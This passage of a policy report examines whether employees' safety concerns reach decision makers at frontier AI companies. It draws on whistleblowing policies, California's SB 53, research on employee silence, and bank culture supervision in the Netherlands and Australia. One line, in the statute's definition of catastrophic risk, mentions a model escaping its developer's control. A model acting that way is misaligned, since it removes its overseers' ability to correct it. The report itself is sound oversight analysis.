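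An AI company's board could commission the same test on its own channel, and should probably do so before looking at the channel's statistics. Testers would submit invented safety concerns of varying severity and record when each one reached the compliance office and the decision maker, and how much of its original content remained. If all of 20 test reports arrived, the board could be 95% confident that the channel loses no more than 14% of reports like these (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). The test would not show whether anyone trusts the channel enough to use it.

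Some compliance professionals dislike the method. In Compliance Week's *When academic studies and hoax hotline claims go off the rails*, Penman objects that fake claims take time away from real ones and that a company might report a hoax to its regulator as a genuine violation. Both objections are fair when outsiders test hundreds of companies without asking. They apply less when the board has approved the test and someone is available to reveal that the report is fake before an investigation gets far. Even then, investigators who know that some reports are fake may mistake a real one for a fake.

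### The concerns people keep to themselves

People who take a complaint outside their company have usually raised it internally first. Soltes cites a figure from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, that 83% of those who reported to its whistleblower hotline had already done so. But that figure covers only people who were persistent enough to contact the regulator. Most people who decide not to tell their boss probably don't tell a regulator either, and what is known about them comes from interviews and experiments.

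*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen in a bad light, for instance as a troublemaker. Others worried about damaging a relationship, or thought that speaking up would change nothing.

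The 85% is a share of people, so it doesn't show how often concerns went unvoiced. If each person had had ten important concerns over a career and had voiced each one with a probability of 83%, about 84% of them would still have held back at least once (1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84). The interviews are good evidence that silence is common and why it happens, but they can't be used to estimate what share of concerns people voice. The sample was also small, at 40 people, and none of them worked on frontier AI.

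James Detert and Amy Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), looked for the unspoken rules behind such decisions, first in interviews at a high-technology company and then in surveys. They identified five beliefs:

- Criticising a piece of work offends the boss who is responsible for it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you say anything.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
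- You shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly stayed silent more, even after the researchers allowed for other explanations such as the boss's behaviour. Employees often bring these beliefs from earlier jobs, school or family. A new and approachable team lead may therefore inherit a quiet team, so silence alone doesn't show that she has punished someone.

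The rule that people should have solid data before speaking up seems especially harmful in AI safety. An engineer who suspects that a model is hiding something usually can't prove it without more tests, and she needs permission to use staff time and computing power for them. If she waits for proof before raising the concern, the model may be released first.

People also withhold bad news when they have nothing to fear from it. In an experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970), volunteers learned that another participant had good or bad news waiting at home. They were more willing to pass on the good news, though they were not responsible for either. The researchers called this reluctance the MUM effect, after "keeping mum about undesirable messages". Middle managers who neither caused nor discovered a fault may therefore still soften or delay a safety concern about it. The effect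 makes people less likely to raise concerns, pass them on, or report them accurately.

Colleagues' reactions also affect whether people report a problem. Welch and Penman describe an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke entered a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it. When two others in the room, secretly working for the experimenters, noticed the smoke and ignored it, 10% did. Engineers are in a similar position when they see a known fault on a shared dashboard every day and nobody reacts. Some will conclude that the fault can't be serious. They will then no longer have a safety concern, so nothing will show up in a survey about withheld concerns.

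An unsent warning about the space shuttle Columbia illustrates several of these pressures. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer at NASA, asked by e-mail for outside help in getting images of the foam damage, and managers refused. On 22 January, six days after the launch, he wrote a warning that the decision was wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and that the damage could be a grave hazard. He mentioned the posters around NASA telling staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. When investigators asked why he hadn't sent the warning, he said that he didn't want to jump the chain of command and that, having already raised the need for images, he would defer to management's judgement.

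In the terms used here, Rocha had voiced his concern, and it had moved upward a little. He held back the strongest version, which was more urgent and addressed to more people. A count of voiced concerns would include his, but an analyst with every message that NASA staff sent that week would find his polite request for images and not the stronger version. The investigators also noted that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, whereas NASA usually required proof that it was safe. The demand for solid data was circular, because the engineers needed the images to provide it.

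Investigators could read Rocha's warning because he had typed it and the text survived. Most people who decide against speaking up don't write a draft. If a company searched its employees' unsent drafts for signs of concern, employees would soon stop writing them.

There is less evidence about silence at AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who want to report dangers, interviewed current and former employees and contractors. Its campaign page, *AI Companies*, reports that a large share didn't know or understand their company's internal reporting system. One person found it uncomfortable even to ask about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on how to report. AIWI campaigns on this issue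 and gives no numbers, so the interviews can't establish how widespread the problem is. But they fit what Milliken and her colleagues heard, since the bad reputation that people feared is a subtle consequence.

### Reporting policies at AI companies

OpenAI has published the most detailed policy on raising concerns of any frontier AI company. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, lets employees, contractors and interns raise an "AI Safety Concern", defined as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm. This is broader than this report's definition of a safety concern, because the harm doesn't have to be serious and the concern doesn't have to need anyone senior to address it. The policy's examples include gaps in testing before a launch and weaknesses in monitoring, so it would clearly have covered the two employees who warned about unmonitored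 tests.

The company wants staff to raise such concerns in ordinary discussion first. If they feel uncomfortable doing so, or think the matter needs more attention, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance write back without learning who the reporter is. From there the path has three steps:

1. Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject.
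2. They may conclude that the right people have already made the decision or are making it.
3. Otherwise they may take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate".

An engineer's concern can therefore reach the board, but Compliance decides whether it does. On a map of the channel, Compliance would be in the same position as Dev, the manager through whom every path from the safety team ran. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't mention an appeal, or a way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome to go directly to the committee. It also calls the Compliance team's independence from the legal department and executives unclear. Lack of independence had been a complaint about the previous policy, under which reports went through the legal team. Transformer's *Can AI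 embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the same lawyers would have had to defend the company.

OpenAI's procedure for reporting misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, includes new timelines that AIWI counts among the policy's main improvements. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30. The separate procedure for AI safety concerns has no deadlines. Compliance tells the reporter when its review is over, and the company warns that not everyone will be satisfied. A file could therefore close without the recorded decision and reasons that the response rate requires.

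OpenAI describes the purpose of the policy's review as finding out whether the right decision makers have made or are making the decision with enough information. Each review comes very close to assessing the reach and fidelity of one concern. If Compliance also recorded whether the decision maker had known about the danger before the report came in, the files would double as a check on the company's ordinary routes. For example, if the decision maker had already known in 12 of 20 cases, that would suggest ordinary discussion had delivered 60% of those concerns. The true figure for all voiced concerns would probably be higher, because people turn to the Integrity Line when they think ordinary discussion has failed. Even so, this would be one of the easiest estimates of transmission to obtain, and it would need no new surveillance.

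Anthropic has published less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded in November 2025 that the company had no public whistleblowing policy, listed three internal channels with confidentiality protections, and planned to share more. By late January 2026, according to AIWI, Anthropic had released a policy on reporting failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. A policy limited to non-compliance would not cover an employee's concern that the commitments themselves are too weak.

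AIWI's campaign page grades six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems, not on how good those systems are. All six say they have a policy, which AIWI calls Level 0. Only OpenAI reaches Level 1, which requires publishing the policy, though the comparison seems to predate Anthropic's release. No company reaches Level 2, which requires evidence of how the system works in practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) came to the same result for a somewhat different group of eight companies, three of them Chinese. All eight scored zero for regularly measuring outcomes, timeliness, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction.

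A zero means that the assessors found no evidence of such figures, though the company may still keep them. Asking companies to publish them is reasonable. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, most of them in the annual report.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel. The company must update the reporter monthly and share "the disclosures and responses" with officers and directors quarterly, which on a natural reading means the reports themselves and not just a count of them. If so, a director can read the engineer's own words, and the statute protects concerns from distortion better than most corporate procedures do.

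The duty falls on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI thought OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, though more probably do now. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff written the same month, names Google, Anthropic and xAI as well as OpenAI among the developers that Californian and EU rules govern.

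The channel covers only a narrow set of safety concerns. The reporter must be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also believe in good faith either that a catastrophic risk has created a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has violated the state's frontier AI law, which includes failing to follow its own published safety framework. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

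In the documented cases at OpenAI, the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off would have had nothing to report under either heading. The investigators who worried about the Tumbler Ridge account probably would not have either, because the danger came from a person with a gun and threatened fewer than 50 people. The employees who warned of unmonitored tests might have been able to report them if the company's framework had promised monitoring, or if they could foresee a billion dollars of damage. LawAI criticises the threshold on similar grounds, noting that, as the act is worded, a risk of 49 deaths would not meet it.

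An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law. That part also doesn't protect contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a business with $500 million in revenue, but an employee can also sue.

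Federal law gives some employees a reason to avoid internal channels. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's anti-retaliation provisions, which protect people who report to the SEC, don't cover those who report only to their employer. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't by itself show that reporting internally is riskier, because if 80% or 90% of whistleblowers start inside, most retaliation cases would involve them even if the two routes were equally risky. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower provisions, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

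The quarterly rule is also slow compared with the pace of releases. Suppose that directors get the reports on the last day of each 90-day quarter, and that an employee reports a danger 30 days before a release. The directors will see the report before the release only if it is filed in the last 30 days of the quarter, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, the company can obey the law and still release the model before the board has seen the warning. A simple remedy would be to send the directors any open report about a model before they or the executives approve its release.

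According to AIWI, OpenAI's policy refers to the law but doesn't explicitly commit the company to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, yearly notice to employees of their rights or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The company may do all of these in practice. AIWI also credits the company for opening the anonymous channel to everyone, not only covered employees.

The act won't give outsiders the statistics they lack either. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed. This won't include concerns that employees raise only through their company's own channel. Outsiders also can't use California's public records law to get the employee reports that the state holds, because the act exempts them.

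### What usage figures could add

AIWI asks companies to fill this gap themselves. Its Level 2 list includes the number of reports received and resolved, their outcomes, the share that were anonymous, retaliation complaints, how many reporters later left the company, how satisfied reporters were, and survey evidence that staff know and trust the system. AIWI adds that a low number of reports is not necessarily good, which agrees with Stubben and Welch's findings.

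Of the listed measures, the total number of reports is the least useful for judging whether concerns reach decision makers. The share of reporters who left within a year is harder for a company to improve by changing the reporting form, though with eight reporters, a single resignation would change it by more than 12 percentage points. The list also lacks the two most important dates, which are when the decision maker opened the report and when the related decision took effect.

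Survey evidence also lets an assessor roughly estimate how many concerns never became files, including those that left no trace in any company record. In the invented company, staff noticed 100 concerns and took 6 to the web form. An anonymous survey, of the kind that bank supervisors use, could ask people who had noticed a serious concern whether they had reported it there. If 6% said yes, dividing the 6 files by 0.06 would give the correct total of 100. The method is fragile with such small numbers, since a survey result of 3% would give an estimate of 200 and a result of 12% would give 50. It also goes wrong when several people report the same fault or when those who stayed silent also skip the survey.

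## How bank supervisors assess whether staff speak up and are heard

For about fifteen years, the Dutch central bank has sent psychologists into financial companies to find out how staff make decisions, who is listened to and who keeps quiet. Supervisors elsewhere have copied parts of the method, and Australia has held a public inquiry into why one large bank didn't act on warnings. These assessments cover the stages that message archives and hotline files record badly, especially noticing and understanding. The evidence on how to carry them out is much better than the evidence on whether they prevent disasters.

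### Why supervisors turned to culture

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors concentrated on a bank's accounts, capital and formal controls. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 book by the Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank) for other supervisors, argues that this approach missed one cause of the crisis, which lay more in how directors behaved than in how banks' governance was designed. For example, a bank can have a well-designed risk committee whose members never contradict the chief executive.

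*Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019), an independent study of the Dutch programme, reports that most regulators responded to the financial crisis with more rules, such as higher capital requirements and limits on bonuses. Those that addressed culture mostly dealt with individuals, for instance by vetting directors, but the Dutch central bank decided to examine groups. Two of its staff spent seven months reading research on leadership, decision-making and organisations, and from 2010 it recruited four organisational psychologists, two specialists in managing change and two lawyers. Some of the bank's staff were sceptical at first and wondered whether this was a job for management consultants. VoxEU calls the bank the first supervisor in the world to target culture and behaviour as risk factors.

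### The Dutch method

De Nederlandsche Bank's *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* describes how examiners assess, among other things, whether everyone can make themselves heard. They use a three-layer model adapted from the work of the management scholar Edgar Schein. The central bank draws the model as an iceberg because outsiders can see only the top layer directly.

| Layer | What it covers | Example concerning escalation |
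|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What people visibly do when they decide, lead and communicate | Staff wait too long before taking a disagreement to senior managers |
| Group dynamics | How people in a group treat each other, and who has influence | Risk and compliance staff have lower status than those who bring in business, so they struggle to get a hearing |
| Mindset | Beliefs and values that people take for granted | Managers think that someone who brings them a problem lacks competence |

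The examples come from De Nederlandsche Bank's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), a review of its work at banks since 2015. They show why the lower layers matter for choosing a remedy. An assessor who saw only the late escalation might recommend a new procedure, but staff who expect to look incompetent if they escalate a problem probably wouldn't use it.

The central bank usually chooses an institution because of a worrying sign, such as an incident or a major change in its leadership. In one case, a medium-sized firm kept breaking rules despite a fine and a stronger position for its risk managers. Its regular supervisors couldn't work out why, so they asked the behaviour and culture team for help.

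Examiners first read documents, including the organisation chart, codes of conduct and existing staff surveys. They then pick one important decision, such as a merger or a new product, and obtain the minutes and analysis behind it. This keeps later interviews focused on what people did, since almost any director will say that the board welcomes criticism. In an AI company, the obvious choice would be the decision to release a particular model.

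Before going further, the examiners meet the management board in person. They acknowledge that they are asking the board to be open in a relationship it cannot refuse. Each director then fills in a self-assessment about how the board makes decisions and how its members treat each other. Some directors have replied by referring to their CVs, or have written that they didn't understand the questions. The examiners generally insist on an answer.

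Examiners rely mainly on interviews with directors and staff at banks and insurers, and sometimes with people in risk management, compliance and audit. They ask what role each person was supposed to play in the chosen decision and what he or she actually did, and look for contradictions. They also listen for words that keep coming up. On one board, everybody talked about "respect", so the examiners asked each director what it meant. They concluded that the directors were still getting to know each other and were too polite to criticise, and recorded this as a risk.

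A survey can reach employees at every level. For example, the central bank has surveyed staff on whether leaders behave according to the organisation's core values. Responses show what staff think of their leaders, but not how often those with a concern voice it.

Two examiners also sit in on a board meeting and note who speaks, how often and for how long, whom the chair invites to speak, and whether a comment has any effect. They pay little attention to the subject under discussion. At one meeting, the chief executive and the finance chief whispered while the chairman was talking, and another director repeatedly looked out of the window. All the directors later admitted that they distrusted one another. The examiners consider one meeting too little evidence for major conclusions, so they usually observe it late in the process to check the impression they have already formed.

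Each interviewer first sorts their own findings, and then the team looks for patterns together. The team accepts a pattern as a conclusion only if several instruments support it. Colleagues from outside the team challenge the findings before the team writes its final assessment, which is then challenged again.

Suppose examiners used this method at the fictional AI company described at the start of this report, and chose to study the decision about its latest release.

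| Instrument | What the examiners find | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Nobody objected to the release | There was nothing to object to |
| Interviews | Four of six team leads describe a problem they raised late because they wanted to solve it first | They usually do solve such problems |
| Survey | 40% of staff who noticed a serious concern told nobody | Some of the concerns turned out to be wrong |
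| Observed meeting | The safety lead speaks for two minutes in ninety, and nobody asks a question | Everyone had read the safety report beforehand |

Each finding has an innocent explanation, but all four together would justify concluding that people raise problems too late or not at all. The examiners would also have some idea why, since team leads feel they need a solution first. The survey gives a voicing rate of 60%, but the examiners would not have a reach rate, because the method doesn't count how many concerns reached the chief executive.

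Self-assessments, interviews and observed meetings all rely on evidence from directors, so agreement between them is less convincing than it would be if the evidence came from different people. If directors sincerely but wrongly believe that they welcome bad news, the board may look open in all three. Supervisors should therefore give more weight to evidence from people below the board on questions about staff concerns.

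The central bank's response depends on how serious the findings are and whether the board recognises them. If the board fails to see a serious problem, the central bank tells it what to do and expects quick action. In milder cases, the examiners hold a "challenging dialogue", in which they question the board's assumptions and explain what they expect it to fix. They prefer persuasion because they think people change their habits more readily when they want to. They return later to see what has changed.

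### What the Dutch examinations found

By 2015 the central bank had carried out just over 50 examinations, with 20 at banks, 17 at insurers, 11 at pension funds and 6 at trust offices. More than half of the boards had serious problems with their culture, such as a dominant chief executive whom docile colleagues didn't challenge. Some directors lost their jobs because of the supervision. The number of examinations later reached 100, according to FINSIA, which also reports that the team had 13 experts and found potentially risky patterns in most of the organisations.

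The 2023 review covers 19 banks, nine of them from outside the Netherlands. The central bank saw progress since 2015. Most of the banks had worked to improve their decision-making, for instance by explicitly recording the opinions of risk and compliance staff. At some, staff felt freer to disagree because senior managers were approachable and took dissent seriously.

The most relevant pattern in the review is a "short-term action reflex". Senior managers wanted quick fixes, and at many banks they implied that staff should find their own solutions instead of coming to them. Staff became reluctant or even afraid to discuss problems they couldn't solve. People waited too long to escalate disagreements between departments, and senior managers received overly positive reports. In this report's terms, the reflex lowered the voicing rate, delayed transmission and reduced fidelity.

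The reflex had different origins at different banks. Some boards had great faith in their own abilities, while others believed that every problem has a solution. Both kinds of board might discourage bad news, so a transmission rate wouldn't distinguish them, but the central bank thinks that changing them requires different approaches and different people.

The review also found that too many minor decisions went up to executive boards, leaving too little time for strategic ones. Important warnings can therefore get lost even in a company with a lot of upward communication, and an analyst who counted messages to the chief executive might rate such a company highly.

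Managers also sent signals without intending to. One bank officially gave risk management a high priority, but its leaders paid close attention only to commercial successes and did not highlight business that staff had turned down as too risky. Employees inferred that sales mattered more. Staff at an AI company that celebrates every launch and never mentions the ones it delayed would probably draw a similar conclusion.

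About half of the 19 banks overrated their own risk culture, and the examiners found even less critical discussion at these banks than at the others. That is a good reason not to rely on a company's description of itself. The central bank mostly examined banks it was already worried about, so the proportion may not hold for banks in general.

### Why warnings failed at Commonwealth Bank

Australia's best-known assessment was a one-off inquiry into Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest financial institution. The bank had mis-sold financial products and charged customers for advice they never received. In 2017 the financial-crime agency AUSTRAC took it to court over breaches of money-laundering rules. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, then appointed a panel of three to find out how this could happen. For its report, *Prudential Inquiry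 into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), the panel interviewed directors and staff, read board papers and minutes, surveyed employees and traced selected problems through the bank.

Staff at the bank did raise problems. The number of issues they identified rose by 24% in 2016, probably because the chief executive at the time had emphasised speaking up and the bank ran a campaign called SpeakUP. But many of the new issues were symptoms of the same few problems, and leaders put much less effort into solving problems than into finding them. Managers often knew about a weakness before an auditor or regulator pointed it out, but began to fix it only afterwards.

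In one case, managers learned of gaps in a business unit's controls in December 2011. They did nothing until APRA required action a year later, and in April 2013 an outside firm found the same weaknesses. The bank started a repair project that May and ended it in January 2015, although internal auditors had warned that there wasn't enough evidence to close some of the issues. Work resumed only after the auditors issued a critical report that October. A March 2018 report confirmed that the gaps were closed, more than six years after managers learned of them. An assessor who checked only whether concerns reached management would have counted this case as a success in 2011.

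The bank's rules also made it easier to escalate harm that had already happened than harm that might happen. The bank called something that had already gone wrong an "incident" and a weakness that might cause harm later an "issue". An incident that cost more than A$1 million went to the executive committee. That committee didn't receive reports on issues from each business unit, and the bank's policies didn't clearly set out when an issue should go to the board's risk committee. Most safety concerns at an AI company are issues in this sense, so an assessor should check whether the company's escalation rules cover dangers that haven't yet caused harm.

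Similarly, the board received average customer satisfaction scores, on which the bank ranked first among its main competitors, but no figures or analysis on complaints. A few customers with terrible experiences barely affect an average. For the same reason, the average score for staff comfort with speaking up could be high even if a safety team is afraid to do so.

The staff survey asked whether people were confident that the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct through a confidential channel. About 95% of executive general managers said they were, compared with 68% of middle managers. The panel also checked whistleblower cases and found that the bank had followed its policy in every one. Staff can evidently doubt that they would be protected even when the bank handles reports according to its policy. Any company that surveys its staff should publish the results by seniority,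 because the people who design the reporting channel are probably the most confident in it.

The panel blamed fear less than complacency from financial success, a habit of reacting to problems instead of anticipating them, and a failure to learn from mistakes. It also found a friendly, trusting atmosphere in which colleagues sought consensus, criticised each other too little and excused bad results because people had meant well. The bank might have scored very well on a survey that asked only about fear. This seems a real danger for AI companies too, since many of their staff believe in the company's mission and like their colleagues.

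### Signs in records that already exist

Some of the panel's most useful figures came from records the bank already had. Such indicators are unobtrusive, meaning they don't rely on answers to questions, which people can tailor.

| Record | Figure |
|---|---|
| Time to resolve issues rated high or very high | Rose from 200 to 275 days over three years |
| Open issues with these ratings, from unsatisfactory audits, whose deadline the bank had extended at least twice | More than 25% in October 2017 |
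| Audit issues that business units closed without fully removing the risk | 12% in the first half of 2016 and 8% in the second |
| Customer complaints that staff reviewed for wider problems | 3.4%, according to a 2015 board paper |

An AI company that logs safety issues could calculate most of these figures in an afternoon. It would need to read time to resolution alongside the share of issues that managers closed too early, because the easiest way to shorten resolution time is to close issues without fixing them.

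A speak-up campaign can make such figures worse. If issues arrive and leave at steady rates, the number open equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the days each stays open. If 24% more issues arrive and each takes 275 days instead of 200, the backlog eventually grows by about 70% (1.24 × 1.375 = 1.71). The two figures from Commonwealth Bank cover different periods and types of issue, so this isn't an estimate of its backlog, but internal auditors reported that the volume of issues was putting pressure on staff. A company that encourages people to speak up should therefore also add staff to handle the issues raised.

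Like hotline files, these records omit issues that staff never logged. They also depend on honest ratings, since a manager can keep an issue off the list of serious ones by rating it minor.

### Did any of this predict trouble?

Some of the evidence at Commonwealth Bank was available before the scandal. In December 2014, an internal audit report on money-laundering controls found that the bank had closed four of the five issues it looked at without fully dealing with the risk. AUSTRAC sued the bank over money-laundering breaches less than three years later. In December 2015, APRA told the bank that it wasn't effectively identifying, escalating and addressing significant operational risks. The bank accepted some specific criticisms but rejected that general conclusion, which the panel's report largely confirmed in 2018.

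Both warnings are impressive, but they come from one bank, chosen because it got into trouble. Other banks may have had equally poor audit records without a scandal. Ordinary auditors and supervisors produced both warnings without using psychologists or observing board meetings. The culture inquiry did more to explain why the bank hadn't listened than to discover that something was wrong.

The evidence for the Dutch programme is mostly opinion. An independent consultancy reviewed it favourably, based on consultations with directors of nine institutions, experts and other interested parties. Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including central bank staff, executives and advisers to the industry. They interviewed whoever accepted an invitation, and several bankers declined, so people with bad experiences may be missing. The central bank refused to let them quote its staff. They did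 not try to measure the programme's effectiveness, and they conclude that its tangible effect "remains unproven".

Their interviews contain some signs of influence. Several people alluded to a dysfunctional chief executive whom the central bank persuaded to leave, and who later thanked it. One board member was furious about a report, but two years later the board had made the changes it proposed. At another institution, the follow-up found little change and lasting resentment. A lawyer who advises boards said that non-executive directors had begun to ask tougher questions.

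Bankers disagreed about whether the examiners see normal behaviour. One said directors forget about the observers after five minutes, and Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, gave De Nederlandsche Bank a similar account. But another chief executive told Conley et al. that his colleagues had acted so strangely that he asked them what was happening. His board settles its disagreements before an observed meeting in case the examiners misread them. An adviser said some of his clients postpone sensitive topics. If that is common, observers will miss the discussions in which a safety concern is most likely to come up.

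Several bankers also thought the examiners spent too much time on the top of the organisation. One said they "stopped at board minus one", meaning one level below the board, and another suggested giving the examiners three months to wander around the bank without instructions. An examiner who talks mostly to directors can learn how they treat the warnings they receive, but little about warnings that stopped several levels below them. The central bank has recognised this gap, and its later examinations sometimes included middle managers and commercial teams.

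To test whether the examiners' findings predict later problems, someone would have to compare them with what happened afterwards. Outsiders can't do this, because the central bank keeps its reports confidential and anonymises its examples. The central bank could, but one difficulty is that if a bank fixes its problems after an examination, the scandal may never happen and a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

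The other limitation is the small number of banks. Suppose the examiners had found poor escalation at 10 of the 19 banks, and four of the 19 later had a scandal. Even if all four came from the group of 10, that would happen by chance about 5% of the time (10/19 × 9/18 × 8/17 × 7/16 = 0.054). A perfect record would therefore be only moderately strong evidence, and an imperfect one would be weak. It would be better to predict smaller, more common failures, such as repeated audit findings or missed deadlines for repairs, because they would provide more outcomes to test.

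### Supervisors who favour culture work and those who are careful

Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* collects the views of current and former supervisors. Starling has a commercial interest in the subject, so it is unlikely to be neutral about how much attention culture deserves, and the supervisors who agreed to take part may care more about culture than their colleagues do. Even so, the contributors disagree on some points.

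Mirea Raaijmakers, who helped establish the Dutch programme, argues in Starling Insights that people need to "feel the pain" before they really change. She notes that the countries that adopted parts of the Dutch approach, such as Australia, had all suffered some kind of pain first. Other participants see cultural problems as an early warning that a firm's governance will fail, though Starling Insights concedes that the relationship between the two remains "unhelpfully murky".

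Steven Maijoor, chair of supervision at the same Dutch central bank, is more reserved. "I'm a little bit careful to focus too much on the culture part," he says in Starling Insights. He sees a strong link between governance and culture. But he thinks supervision is ultimately about behaviour, which governance affects, and that supervisors shouldn't be too philosophical about it.

Maijoor's approach seems the better place to start when assessing whether concerns reach decision makers. An assessor can establish behaviour, such as whether the safety lead received a warning before a release, without a theory of culture. Rules about who must receive which information are also easier to change than beliefs. The deeper layers become useful once the assessor knows that warnings are failing to reach decision makers and wants to know why, as in the Dutch banks where staff feared looking incompetent.

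Supervisors also disagree about whether to score a bank's culture. The Dutch central bank tried a numerical measure in an early pilot and dropped it, and its staff think assessing culture will always take judgement. Some of the bankers Conley and colleagues interviewed were glad, because they feared a box-ticking exercise. Others wanted something more objective, and one said his bank's regular surveys could predict problems, although he gave no evidence that they had. A supervisor in Starling Insights recommends combining a framework with judgement. That seems sensible for AI companies too, because an assessor can count the warnings that arrived before a release but will need judgement to decide whether the chief executive understood them.

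### What carries over to AI companies

Much of the technique would work in an AI company with little change, though the conditions that make bank supervision possible are harder to reproduce. Assessors could study one release from start to finish, ask people what they did rather than what they value, and have colleagues who weren't involved challenge the findings. They could also compare executives' answers with those of the people who test the models.

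The most obvious difference between bank supervisors and outside evaluators at AI companies is legal power. A bank can't refuse an examination, and regulators require banks to keep business messages and have fined those that didn't. After the Commonwealth Bank inquiry, APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). The bank also gave APRA an enforceable undertaking (APRA, 2018). Outside evaluators mostly depend on an invitation from the AI company, so the company can limit what they see or choose not to invite them back.

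Many Dutch bankers, however, believed that the examiners' findings could influence the central bank's separate test of whether a person is fit to be a director. Central bank staff denied any direct connection. Conley and colleagues think the bankers' suspicion sometimes damaged trust, but the lawyer who had seen boards improve thought hardly any of the improvement would have happened without it. An evaluator with no power over anyone's career might hear franker answers at an AI company but find that nobody acts on the report.

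Bank supervisors also have many more firms to compare. The Australian panel used a consultancy's knowledge of banks around the world to decide what good practice looked like. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and none has published a similar assessment. The shortage of comparisons may matter less than it seems, since De Nederlandsche Bank warns that even banks can be compared only to a certain extent. An assessor can also compare a company's results over time, as with message metadata.

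The Dutch team took years to build, and some bankers still thought its members too junior to judge experienced directors. An AI company would need examiners who understand both group behaviour and the technology. A psychologist might notice that an engineer went quiet when a certain test came up but not realise that the result should have delayed the release. An examiner trained as an engineer might understand the result but not notice the silence. Pairing the two in each interview would be the simplest solution, though it would double the cost.

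Finally, banks change slowly enough that the findings of a long inquiry can still apply when it ends. The Australian inquiry took eight months and concentrated on the previous five years, and the bank's board and senior leadership were fairly stable for much of that period. In eight months, an AI company might release several models, reorganise its safety team and change who approves a release. A finding that warnings stop with a particular manager could be out of date before the report is finished. Beliefs such as "don't bring me a problem without a solution" probably last longer, although doubling the staff in a year may change those too. An assessor of an AI company would do better to study each major release soon after it happens, with a few interviews and a short survey, than to spend most of a year on one thorough report.

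## How staff and managers can distort the measures

Once a company starts measuring how safety concerns travel, people have a reason to change how they write, label and forward them. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse" once somebody tries to use it for control. *Goodhart's Law* (Central Bank Online, 2018) reproduces his later account, in which he says he meant the remark as a humorous, throwaway line. Statistical relationships involving the money supply were breaking down in the 1970s, and the measures that central banks had chosen as targets seemed to be the worst affected.

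In an AI company, a message in an executive's inbox usually means the executive knows about the problem. That is a fair assumption when nobody counts the messages, but it becomes much weaker when a team lead is evaluated on how many concerns reached the inbox.

### Better figures from the same 12 answers

In the invented company, staff notice 100 concerns a year and voice 60 of them. The chief executive receives 30 and answers 12. The table shows what an assessor would record if people began to work around the measures. The assessor takes the number noticed from an anonymous survey and the other figures from company records.

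| What people do | Voiced | Received | Answered | Transmission | Reach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 60 | 30 | 12 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Staff copy the chief executive on every concern | 60 | 60 | 12 | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Managers relabel 20 stalled concerns as technical questions | 40 | 30 | 12 | 75% | 30% | 40% |
| The chief executive's office closes all 30 files early, with a stock reason | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 30% | 100% |
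| The chief executive avoids receiving the 18 concerns that would go unanswered | 60 | 12 | 12 | 20% | 12% | 100% |
| The chief executive avoids those 18, and managers relabel all 48 that don't arrive | 12 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 12% | 100% |

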